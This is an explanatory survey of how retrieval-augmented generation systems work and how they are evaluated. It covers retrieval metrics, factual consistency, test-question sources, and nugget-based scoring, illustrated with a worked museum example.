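# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation and measuring factual consistency

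## How a retrieval-augmented system works and how it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions using passages fetched from a document collection. A RAG system has two main parts: a retriever, which finds the passages, and a generator, a language model that writes an answer from them. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) traces the method to work at Meta AI in 2020. Lawyers and shop staff now use versions of it to get answers to questions, and Google uses one to produce the AI summaries above its search results.

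A language model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, so it does not cover yesterday's news or a company's private files. Retraining the model on new material is expensive and can damage its existing abilities, and outsiders cannot do it if the maker keeps the weights private. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) give these as the reasons RAG became the default way to supply missing knowledge.

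Testing a retrieval-augmented system is harder than testing a search engine because a wrong answer may come from the retriever or the generator, and the generator may produce a right answer without using the passages. Evaluators therefore score the passages and the answer separately. They also check the answer's factual consistency, which means whether the source (in RAG, the retrieved passages) supports every statement in it. Papers also call this faithfulness or groundedness.

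### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into passages, or "chunks", because a search needs units of a workable size. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, suggest about 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for short questions and 512 for summarization, but note that no rule fits every case. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, recommends 300 to 500 tokens, with an overlap of 10 to 15% between neighbouring chunks. The simplest splitters cut after a fixed number of tokens, which sometimes splits a thought in half. Others cut at paragraph breaks, or use a language model to find where the topic changes.

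The system then builds at least one index, and often two. A keyword index records which words occur in which passages. A vector index stores an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

When a question arrives, keyword search ranks the passages by the words they share with it. The standard formula, BM25, adds up this quantity for each word of the question:

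IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length. IDF is a weight that is higher for words found in fewer passages. The setting k, usually between 1.2 and 2.0, limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b, usually 0.75, sets how strongly the formula corrects for length. Vector search instead compares embeddings, usually by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d. This cosine is (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

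Keyword search is good at matching names and product codes but can miss a passage on "visiting hours" when the question mentions "opening times". Vector search handles such paraphrases but is less reliable on product codes. Many systems run both and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues consider a robust default because the two methods fail on different queries.

This first search is fast and rough. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, then improves the order of the candidates. Van Duijn and colleagues advise reranking the top hundred and keeping six to twelve. The system puts those passages into a prompt with the question and instructions, such as to decline if there is too little evidence. The generator then writes the answer, in many systems with citations so that readers can check the statements.

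### Searching in several rounds

Early systems went through these steps once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of newer designs, identifies the weakness of this approach as searching before any reasoning about the question. If the first query is poor, no later step can correct it.

Some questions also require the answer to one search before the next search is possible. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that asks for the average product rating of whichever seller presented a certain tin of vegetables. A system has to find the seller before it can look up the ratings.

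Many systems of 2025 and 2026 therefore search in a loop. The model writes a query, examines the results and searches again. *ITER* (2026) traces this pattern to earlier tool-using systems such as WebGPT and ReAct. In "agentic" RAG, the model controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, all of which programmers used to fix in advance. Some developers train models to do this directly. Search-R1, for instance, is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer.

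Extra rounds of searching take time. Tang and colleagues cite measurements from Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system that sorts questions by difficulty. It took 0.35 seconds per question without a search, 3.08 with one search and 27.18 with several. Running several searches on questions that needed only one took about nine times as long and made the answers slightly worse. Extra rounds also make testing harder, because a score for the final answer doesn't show which searches helped.

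### What goes wrong at each step

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that legal research tools that use RAG could still produce a real citation for a judge who never existed. The paper quotes a Thomson Reuters executive who claimed in February 2024 that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's legal research tool.

Each step of the pipeline can fail in its own way. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list of these failures. Leung and colleagues built a pipeline like those used in industry and sorted its errors into 16 types. The table below takes its splitting, searching, reranking and generating cases from this list. The row on prompts follows Wu and colleagues, and the last row follows *Doctor-RAG* (2026),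 which classifies the errors of systems that search repeatedly.

| Step | What goes wrong | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A cut separates a name from the fact about it. The passage on Pacific typhoons mentions only "the country", so a search about the Philippines misses it. | A vague answer: the Philippines has typhoons because of its location, climate and topography. |
| Indexing | The index still holds an old version of a page. | Last year's price, presented as current. |
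| Searching | A question about two companies brings back passages on only one. | Half an answer, or an invented second half. |
| Reranking | The right passage turns up but lands below the cut-off. | A remark that the context does not mention a defendant's sentence, although the court record does. |
| Building the prompt | Too many passages exceed the model's input limit, and the cut can remove part of the question. | An answer that ignores something the user asked. |
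| Generating | The model misreads a passage, adds a detail or answers when it should decline. | A flat statement that a company raised no money in December 2018, when the passages had nothing on fundraising that month. |
| Citing | The link is real, but the page behind it does not support the statement. | A reference that looks like proof until someone opens it. |
| Searching again | A wrong assumption in one round sends the next search after the wrong person or company. | A slow and confident answer about the wrong thing. |

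*Doctor-RAG* also lists a failure that belongs to the test: a right answer that loses its mark because its wording differs from the reference.

It is less certain how often each step causes errors. Leung and colleagues put 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine to their system and got 832 wrong answers. Their automatic classifier attributed 272 of these to generation, 262 to searching, 239 to splitting and 59 to reranking. These counts are rough, because on 377 errors that the researchers also labelled by hand, the classifier chose the same step only 57.8% of the time. The researchers attributed a larger share of those errors to searching (161 of the 377) and a smaller share to generation (93). Fabrication was the classifier's main diagnosis in only 34 of the 832 cases. Two changes before the generation step, splitting at sentence boundaries and passing on more passages,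 cut the number of errors to 534.

The mix of errors also depends on the questions. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which describes a system that searches in rounds, attributes 32.5% of the system's errors overall to retrieval and 31.0% to generation. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that mostly need a single fact, retrieval accounted for 47% of errors.

Replacing one step of a system with a perfect version is a more convincing test than labelling errors afterwards. Choi and colleagues did this with retrieval. On their hardest questions whose last step relied on text, their system answered 22% correctly with its own searches and 97% when given the correct evidence, so the generator was hardly a bottleneck there. However, their shop data was simulated, and real documents are probably messier and easier to misread.

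### Factual consistency and correctness

Correctness is agreement with the facts, or with a reference answer that stands in for them. An answer can be correct without being consistent with the retrieved documents, and vice versa. Yu, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish the two by what the evaluator compares the answer with, which is the retrieved documents for consistency and a sample answer for correctness.

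The table gives an example of each combination. The marriage example is a hypothetical answer from Magesh and colleagues, and the Shakespeare example comes from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). The other two are real answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The Miami Herald reported both in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times.

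| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent with the source** | The US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established it. | A journalist is a champion hot-dog eater, according to a blog post in which he had invented the contest. |
| **Not consistent with the source** | Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, from a document that mentions only *Hamlet*. | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, beside a link to a page that lists him. |

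Some cases don't fit neatly into one cell. Google's summary said the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987. It opened in 1986, but one of the cited pages gave both years, so that page both supported and contradicted the summary.

Lawyers also use "grounded" in a stricter sense. Magesh and colleagues require an answer to be supported by law that governs the question. One tool relied on a valid case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has since overturned. The answer matched its source, so a computer scientist could call it grounded, but for a lawyer it is wrong.

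How often answers are correct, supported by the retrieved evidence, both or neither varies greatly between settings. Choi and colleagues graded 16,800 answers from ten language models and found that 42.0% were both correct and supported, 24.7% were supported but incorrect, 0.9% were correct but unsupported, and 32.4% were neither. Because 37% of the supported answers were wrong, a high consistency score would have been a poor indicator of correctness in this data.

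Google's summaries show nearly the opposite pattern. Oumi, a start-up that offers tools for building custom AI models, tested them on SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 summaries contained the right answer. Of all the summaries, 39% were correct and fully supported by the cited pages, while 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported statement.

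Much of the contrast probably comes from the questions. No model could have memorized the sales records of simulated shops, whereas SimpleQA asks about public facts that a model may already know. Oumi's figure also has weaknesses. The company could see only the text Google cited, and the model may have received more. Oumi checked its automatic judge by hand on only a small sample. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. That objection applies more to the 91% than to the gap between 91 and 39.

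Correctness and support can move in opposite directions. On 158 questions that Oumi ran both before and after Google upgraded the underlying model, the share of summaries that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Discarding every unsupported answer can therefore remove many correct ones. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific papers, with a check that could withhold answers lacking support. On 41 multiple-choice questions, 15 of the 16 answers that failed the check were correct, and enforcing it would have cut accuracy from 90% to 54%. The sample is tiny, but the model could clearly often answer correctly from memory. Still, readers have nothing to check an unsupported answer against, so they cannot tell whether the model's memory is right.

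### Contradicted and unsupported statements

A statement can lack support because it conflicts with the source (a contradicted statement) or because the source does not cover what it says (an unsupported statement). An unsupported statement may well be true. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls the first kind "refuted" and the second "ungrounded". Many graders merge them. For example, the instructions in *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual test collection, put both under "Not Supported".

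Merging unsupported and contradicted claims into one category can hide a large difference between systems. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares four systems that answer questions about long past conversations. In one, 92.5% of the claims (single checkable statements) had support, but 17.7% of the answers contradicted the conversation. In another, 89.6% of the claims had support, and 4.6% of the answers contradicted the conversation. Labeling claims only as supported or not supported would rank the first system higher, although most users would be better off with the second.

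Three terms recur in work on evaluating these systems. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores, such as an automatic metric's scores and people's ratings, rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good outputs that a metric passes and the share of bad outputs it rejects, so a metric that passes everything gets 50%, however rare the bad outputs are.

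### The museum example

An invented case makes these distinctions concrete and is small enough to calculate with. A visitor asks for a museum's Sunday hours and ticket price. The retriever returns three passages in this order:

1. An account of the museum's founding.
2. "Open daily from 10:00 to 17:00, Sundays to 16:00."
3. "Adults 12 euros, children under 12 free."

The generator's answer has four sentences:

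1. The museum is open on Sundays from 10:00 to 17:00.
2. Adults pay 12 euros.
3. Children under 12 enter free.
4. The museum stands next to the central station.

The second passage contradicts the first sentence, because the museum closes at 16:00 on Sundays. The third passage supports the second and third sentences. The fourth sentence is correct but unsupported, because no passage mentions the station. A visitor who relies on the first sentence and arrives at 16:30 on a Sunday will find the museum closed, although the directions in the fourth sentence will still get them there.

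## Choosing test questions and scoring retrieval

One question can show that a system makes mistakes, but to measure how often, an evaluator needs a test set. This is a list of questions, usually with a reference answer to each and a note of which passages contain that answer.

Many researchers use a ready-made question set. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) reviewed 63 papers on RAG evaluation and found 87 existing sets. The most common were HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, all built from public text. A language model has probably read that text in training, so it may answer without using the retrieved passages. Some researchers therefore rewrite the old questions, or write new ones from articles published after the model's training ended. Brehme and colleagues consider public sets usually impractical for a system that searches specialised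 or private documents, so the team has to make its own.

### Where the questions come from

The obvious source of test questions is the people who use the system. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) uses 94 real questions from an internal chatbot at the software company Pega. An expert first removed questions that were not relevant or sensible, then corrected the chatbot's answers to serve as reference answers. Both steps probably make the test easier than real use, because the first removes muddled questions and the second bases the reference answers on the output of a model much like the ones under test.

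Before a system launches, developers have no real user questions to test it with, but they can survey likely users. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) did this for a chatbot they were building for a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and the 89 who replied supplied 322 different questions. Kucia and Gawlik caution that people may write more tersely in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

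Experts can also write questions, but this costs more, and the questions reflect what interests experts. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) based 300 questions about AI policy on articles by policy analysts, with help from some of those analysts. Some of the questions concerned laws too recent to be in the system's document collection.

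The easiest method is to give a language model a document and ask it for a question that the document answers. This also identifies the relevant passage, because the question came from it. Kucia and Gawlik produced 1,851 questions this way with Google's NotebookLM (now Gemini Notebook) and compared them with the students' questions. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. One student wrote "Timetable?", while a generated question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

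The two sets also differed in their topics and in how heavily they relied on a few pages. The generated questions drew on 165 web pages and documents, and the three most used accounted for 15% of the questions. Among the student questions that a single page could answer, three pages accounted for 44%, and the academic calendar alone for 25%. Class schedules made up 27% of the student questions and 8% of the generated ones, while internships made up 2% of the student questions and 10% of the generated ones.

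These differences affected the scores. Kucia and Gawlik measured how often the right page was among the first five results. With vector search, the rate was 85% for the generated questions and 55% for the students'. Combining vector and keyword search raised the rate to 90% for the generated questions but lowered it to 53% for the students', and increased the time per question from 1.6 to 2.7 seconds. Keyword search has more words to match in a long question than in a one-word question like "Timetable?"

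Kucia and Gawlik conclude that generated questions can reverse the ranking of two retrievers. That is a little strong, since the two differ by only three of the 165 student questions. It is safer to say that the hybrid's five-point lead disappeared on those questions. A more worrying result is that a baseline that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages scored 55% on the student questions, the same as the best real retriever.

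Van Elburg and colleagues are more optimistic about using generated questions to compare retriever settings. They ranked four retriever settings and then five generators, once with human questions and once with questions written by GPT-4o. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. For retriever settings, tau averaged 0.84 when they scored answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and 0.67 when they scored similarity of meaning. For generators, tau was often low and sometimes negative. GPT-4o was also one of the generators, so the questions may have suited its style.

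With four systems, swapping one neighbouring pair in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, so these averages are rough. The two studies can also be reconciled, because they varied different parts of retrieval. Van Elburg and colleagues kept one vector retriever and changed how many passages it returned and how similar they had to be to the question. Returning more passages generally helped, regardless of who wrote the questions. Kucia and Gawlik compared search methods, and that comparison depends heavily on how the questions are worded. Generated questions are probably good enough for deciding how many passages to fetch, but not for choosing between keyword and vector search.

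Test questions can favour a particular retriever. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes a system that retrieves related documents, then writes questions that draw on several of them. A retriever similar to the one that system uses could have an advantage on the resulting test.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend using a large set of generated questions to check that the system can find things across the whole collection, and 50 to 100 real questions to choose the retriever.

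### Questions the collection cannot answer

Nearly half of the student questions (157 of 322) had no single fixed page that answered them. Some needed live data or the student's personal details, and others were too vague. The generated set had no such questions because every question was generated from a document, so a test on that set would not show what the chatbot does when it should decline.

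A test set needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to distinguish a system that can tell when an answer is missing from one that declines too often. In a small example from *Beyond Top-K* (2026), the test included five questions that the document could not answer. A system using vector search answered four of them anyway, one using keyword search answered two, and an agentic system answered none. But the agentic system also declined eight questions that did have answers.

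Larger tests found the same weakness in older models. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, has 55 unanswerable questions. When a separate judge identified refusals, the reference answers scored 0.87, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each scored 0.20. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

The easiest way to create an unanswerable question is to withhold the evidence. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* does this by giving each model five irrelevant documents. This tests only the generator, and passages on a different subject should be fairly easy to recognise as useless. Passages that closely resemble the missing evidence are harder to reject. Mathur and colleagues asked, among other questions, which section of the 2026 US defence authorization act creates AI research institutes. The collection held only the acts of earlier years, so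 the retriever returned those, and the generator sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law.

Good unanswerable questions look like ordinary ones and have related material in the collection. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) describes a way to generate them automatically. Its questions also require several passages, so that a system can't rely on a shortcut.

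### Four measures of retrieval

Once the relevant passages are labeled in the test set, we can score the retriever with simple arithmetic. The museum's retriever returned the founding history first, then the opening hours, then the prices. Suppose the opening hours and prices are the only relevant passages in the collection.

| Measure | Definition | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at k | Share of all relevant passages that appear in the first k results | At k = 2: 1 of 2 = 0.50 |
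| Precision at k | Share of the first k results that are relevant | At k = 3: 2 of 3 = 0.67 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| nDCG at k | Value of the actual order divided by the value of the best possible order | At k = 3: 1.13/1.63 = 0.69 |

The last measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, needs more explanation. Each passage has a relevance grade, here 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. The passage at position i contributes

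(2^grade − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

so a relevant passage counts for less the further down it appears. The museum's results give 0 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 0 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13. With the two relevant passages first, the total would be 1 + 0.63 + 0 = 1.63. Dividing the first total by the second gives 0.69.

Evaluators average each measure over all questions. The average of the reciprocal ranks is called the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Reciprocal rank suits a person who scans a list of links and stops at the first good one. It is less suitable for RAG, where the generator receives all the top passages. If the retriever had never found the museum's prices, the reciprocal rank would still be 0.50, but the generator would have nothing to base a price on. Recall at the number of passages the generator receives is better suited to RAG.

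Recall can be misleading too, because it depends on how many relevant passages exist. In a 2025 evaluation with broad questions, described below, the best system had a recall of only 0.24 at 100 results. Each question probably had hundreds of relevant passages, and no answer needed all of them.

These measures come from older research on search engines and remain the standard. Gan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, counted the measures used in 582 conference papers on RAG since autumn 2022. Traditional measures dominated, which Gan and colleagues attribute to their simplicity and to the difficulty of keeping model versions and prompts the same across studies. However, more papers used language models as evaluators in the second half of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 than in any earlier period. By contrast, 41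 of the 63 papers on evaluation that Brehme and colleagues reviewed already used language models to judge RAG systems, and only six compared the models' judgements with people's.

### Who decides that a passage is relevant

All these measures rely on relevance labels without checking them. Brehme and colleagues list 24 papers that evaluate retrieval. Nine used relevance labels from an existing dataset. Another nine used a language model to judge relevance, either by asking it directly or indirectly, such as by checking whether a model could answer correctly from the passage. Two matched keywords, and only one had people judge the retrieved passages.

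Nobody can read a whole collection for every question, so the labels cover only some passages, and the rest are scored as irrelevant. A retriever is therefore marked down for finding a relevant passage that nobody labelled.

The most thorough recent work on relevance comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 105 requests, each two or three sentences long. A model wrote each request from a cluster of related short queries. One request is about the effect of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and also about equipment, training and mindset.

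Few passages cover all of that, so a plain yes or no would not be very informative. The organisers split each request into parts, with a language model making a draft and people correcting it. The assessors then graded each passage by how many parts it covered:

| Grade | What the passage covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with the request |
| 1 | Related, but too general to answer any part |
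| 2 | One part |
| 3 | Two or three parts |
| 4 | Four or more parts |

For the sports request, an essay on how sport reflects a society's values scored 2, while a passage that covered college scholarships, racial integration, business and the popularity of different sports scored 4.

Changing the scale changes the score, even when the passages stay the same. On this scale, the museum's founding history would get a 1, and the passages on hours and prices would get a 2 each. The nDCG at 3 would rise from 0.69 to 0.81 because the history passage at the top now gets some credit. Scores from tests with different scales are therefore not comparable.

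TREC also tested how well automatic methods could reproduce the assessors' judgements, and even the best methods agreed with the assessors in only 30 to 34% of cases. The remaining cases were not all opposite verdicts, because the track counted ties separately from disagreements. Agreement was also low after correcting for chance. The highest Cohen's kappa was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One method that agreed in 32% of cases had a kappa of 0.

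Some of the gap may come from differences in the instructions. The organisers prompted models to deduct one grade for some irrelevant text and two for a lot of it, but the published description of the assessors' scale has no such deduction.

Yet automatic labels ranked whole systems much as the assessors did. On the 22 requests that the assessors had time to judge, the same two systems came first and second by nDCG at 30 results under both kinds of label. The leader scored 0.69 with human labels and 0.68 with automatic ones, while a plain keyword search scored 0.35 and 0.33. The rankings can agree because errors on single passages largely cancel out in an average, as long as they don't favour one system. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the two sets of scores agreed much less closely on individual requests. Automatic labels are therefore reasonable for choosing between two retrievers that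 differ clearly, but they are weak evidence of why a system failed on a particular question.

### Whether the passages are enough

Each grade describes one passage, but the generator has to answer from all the retrieved passages together. If the museum's retriever had stopped after two results, it would have returned a relevant passage but nothing that gave the price.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if they contain enough information to support a plausible and definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

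Under this definition, a passage can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. A passage that gives the wrong opening time is still sufficient, and the error counts against its accuracy. An evaluator can therefore check sufficiency without a reference answer, on live questions as well as test questions. An entailment check, by contrast, starts from a particular answer and tests whether the passages support it.

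Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult cases by hand and tried several automatic methods on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, labelled 93% correctly. An entailment model that tested whether the passages supported the reference answer was right on 83%. Searching the passages for the reference answer did almost as well, at 81%.

They then used Gemini to check popular test sets. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the passages supplied with the set were insufficient for 55% of the questions, even though the questions came from its "answerable" portion. Wrong answers to these questions are hard to attribute to the generator alone.

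The strongest models of 2024 answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the passages supplied one fact the model lacked, and the model's memory supplied the rest. Sometimes the automatic check was wrong.

The models also declined less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 34% to 31%. Some decrease is expected, since the passages answer many of the questions. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining. The rates will be different for today's models, so a team would have to measure them on its own system.

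### Better retrieval without better answers

Mathur and colleagues tested whether improving the retriever's scores also improves the answers, using 947 AI policy documents that experts had divided into 7,893 passages. They further trained an existing retriever, ColBERTv2, on questions about these documents, using pairs of relevant and irrelevant passages. They made three versions, with irrelevant passages taken from automatic search, labels made by hand, or both. They then scored the original retriever and the three new versions on 50 generated questions.

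| Retriever | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 5 | Recall at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Trained, automatic search | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Trained, hand labels | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Trained, both | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Training the retriever worked, judging by the first two columns, but it did not improve the answers. On the 300 questions from analysts' articles, the small generator Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 0.581 with no retrieval, 0.605 with the original retriever and 0.580 with a trained one. A version of the generator trained on human preferences scored 0.601 with the original retriever and 0.559 with the trained one. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 0.777 without web search.

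Mathur and colleagues attribute the result mainly to missing documents. When the collection has nothing on the subject, a retriever still returns the closest match, and the generator may treat it as evidence. One question was how the public sector was expected to speed up the use of AI in South Korea. The collection had nothing on that, so the retriever returned passages from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the generator described them as South Korean policy. Mathur and colleagues argue that a stronger retriever can lead the generator to make such errors more confidently. They give individual cases rather than a count, so it is hard to say how much of the result this explains.

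The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, that the generator may have had fewer relevant passages to use than before. It received the top 20 passages, and recall at 20 fell for all three trained retrievers. They had become better at putting a relevant passage near the top but worse at finding the rest.

Even that is uncertain, because the relevance labels covered only the original retriever's top 50 results for each question. A trained retriever got no credit for good passages it found outside those 50. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the original. The gains in the first two columns are therefore more convincing, and the losses in the third less so.

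The two halves of the experiment also used different questions. The retrieval scores come from 50 questions that a model generated, mostly from the documents and their labels, while the accuracy scores come from 300 questions based on analysts' articles. Kucia and Gawlik's students show how much a retriever's results can change with the kind of question. The drop from 0.605 to 0.580 also amounts to only seven or eight questions out of 300, which could be chance.

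The study is good evidence that a higher reciprocal rank does not guarantee better answers, but much weaker evidence that better retrieval doesn't help. In Choi and colleagues' shop data, supplying the correct evidence greatly improved the answers. A fairer test of the policy system would measure recall at 20 on the same 300 questions, label the top results of all four retrievers, and separately count the questions that the collection cannot answer.

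## Scoring completeness and citations

To score the answer itself, evaluators check whether it contains everything it should and whether its citations support it.

### Comparing words with a reference answer

The oldest methods compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Exact match gives 1 if the two are identical, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. If P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, then

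F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These scores work reasonably well for names and dates, but they are unreliable when the same fact can be worded in several ways. Suppose the reference answer for the museum's hours is "The museum is open on Sundays from 10:00 to 16:00." The generator's sentence gives the wrong closing time but shares nine of the ten words, so its F1 is 0.9. "Visitors can enter between 10am and 4pm" is correct but shares no words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.

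*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) compared overlap scores with people's ratings of short answers. When two answers had no words in common, even the more elaborate overlap measures, ROUGE-L and METEOR, correlated very weakly with the ratings. Neural networks that compare meanings correlated more strongly.

Researchers still score answers by word overlap, sometimes with a language model as a second judge. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against the reference answers. Its grades were consistently higher than the word-overlap scores (F1), but both methods ranked the tested set-ups in the same order. F1 made the gap between giving a model the whole document and giving it retrieved passages look smaller, because two models lost points for adding explanations to yes-or-no answers.

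Long answers are harder to score this way because two good answers to a question like "What causes traffic?" can have little in common. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) found that ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, could not separate valid long answers from invalid ones. Trivial baselines scored almost as high as strong answers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers, and no automatic metric predicted their choices. Xian and Fan (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected 5,236 long answers from language models and had people rate 2,079 of them. They found that answer style, answer length and question type all biased the automatic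 scores.

One solution is to search the long answer for several short ones, as *ASQA* (2022) does for ambiguous questions. For the museum, the short answers could be "10:00", "16:00", "12 euros" and "free", and the search would find three of the four. The phrasing of the rest of the answer no longer matters, but "4pm" would still not match "16:00".

### Scoring an answer by its nuggets

Nugget scoring also uses a list, but matches by meaning instead of wording. A nugget is a piece of information that a good answer should contain. The method dates from a TREC evaluation in 2003, and *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls nugget-based methods the standard for long answers. It has four steps:

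1. Collect the nuggets. A person or a model reads the relevant passages and writes down short facts, each specific enough that a reader can decide whether an answer contains it.
2. Mark each nugget as vital, if an answer without it would not be good, or okay, if it is useful but optional.
3. Match the nuggets to the answer.
4. Divide the number of nuggets found by the number on the list, once for the vital nuggets and once for all of them.

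For the museum question, the list might have three vital nuggets and one okay nugget:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens at 10:00 on Sundays | Vital | Yes |
| Closes at 16:00 on Sundays | Vital | No, the answer gives 17:00 |
| Adults pay 12 euros | Vital | Yes |
| Children under 12 enter free | Okay | Yes |

The answer has two of the three vital nuggets (0.67) and three of all four (0.75).

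Giving the wrong closing time lowers the score as much as leaving it out, although the wrong time is more likely to mislead the reader. The unsupported sentence about the station doesn't lower the score at all. Nugget scores therefore measure completeness and are a poor guide to factual consistency. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) adds a third category, "avoid", for wrong or off-topic content that should lower the score. "Open until 17:00 on Sundays" could go there, but someone has to anticipate the error, and a new system may make a different one.

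### Letting a model write and match the nuggets

Writing a list of nuggets from scratch took TREC's assessors about two and a half hours per question. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, tested whether GPT-4o could write these lists. Their program, AutoNuggetizer, gives the model the passages that an automatic grader rates as at least related to the question. The model builds a list of at most 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long, and revises it as it reads more passages. It then labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important.

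For matching, GPT-4o labels each nugget as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. In the sample answer, the nugget that they captured and sold slaves to Europeans was labeled fully supported, the nugget that they exchanged slaves for firearms partially supported, and the nugget that they waged wars to capture more not supported. The main score is strict, including only vital nuggets and giving credit only for full support.

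Pradeep and colleagues compared these scores with human ones on 45 sets of answers, or "runs", that research groups submitted to the TREC 2024 RAG track. Assessors judged answers to 56 questions. For 36 of the questions, they edited a list that the model had drafted, and for the other 20 they wrote their own. They did all the matching themselves.

The fully automatic scores ranked the runs much as the assessors did. Kendall's tau for the main score was 0.89 on questions where assessors edited the model's draft lists and 0.73 where they wrote the lists from scratch. Part of this difference comes from the second set having fewer questions, since tau was only 0.83 on 20 of the questions with edited lists. The rest may come from the drafts, which could have made the assessors' lists more like the automatic ones.

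Agreement was much weaker when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs separately for each question, with tau averaging between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the score and the type of list. Automatic nuggets, like automatic relevance labels, are therefore better for comparing systems than for explaining individual failures.

Automating only the matching worked better. With the assessors' edited lists and GPT-4o as the matcher, the average tau on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This suggests that a team with only a few hours of expert time should spend them on the lists.

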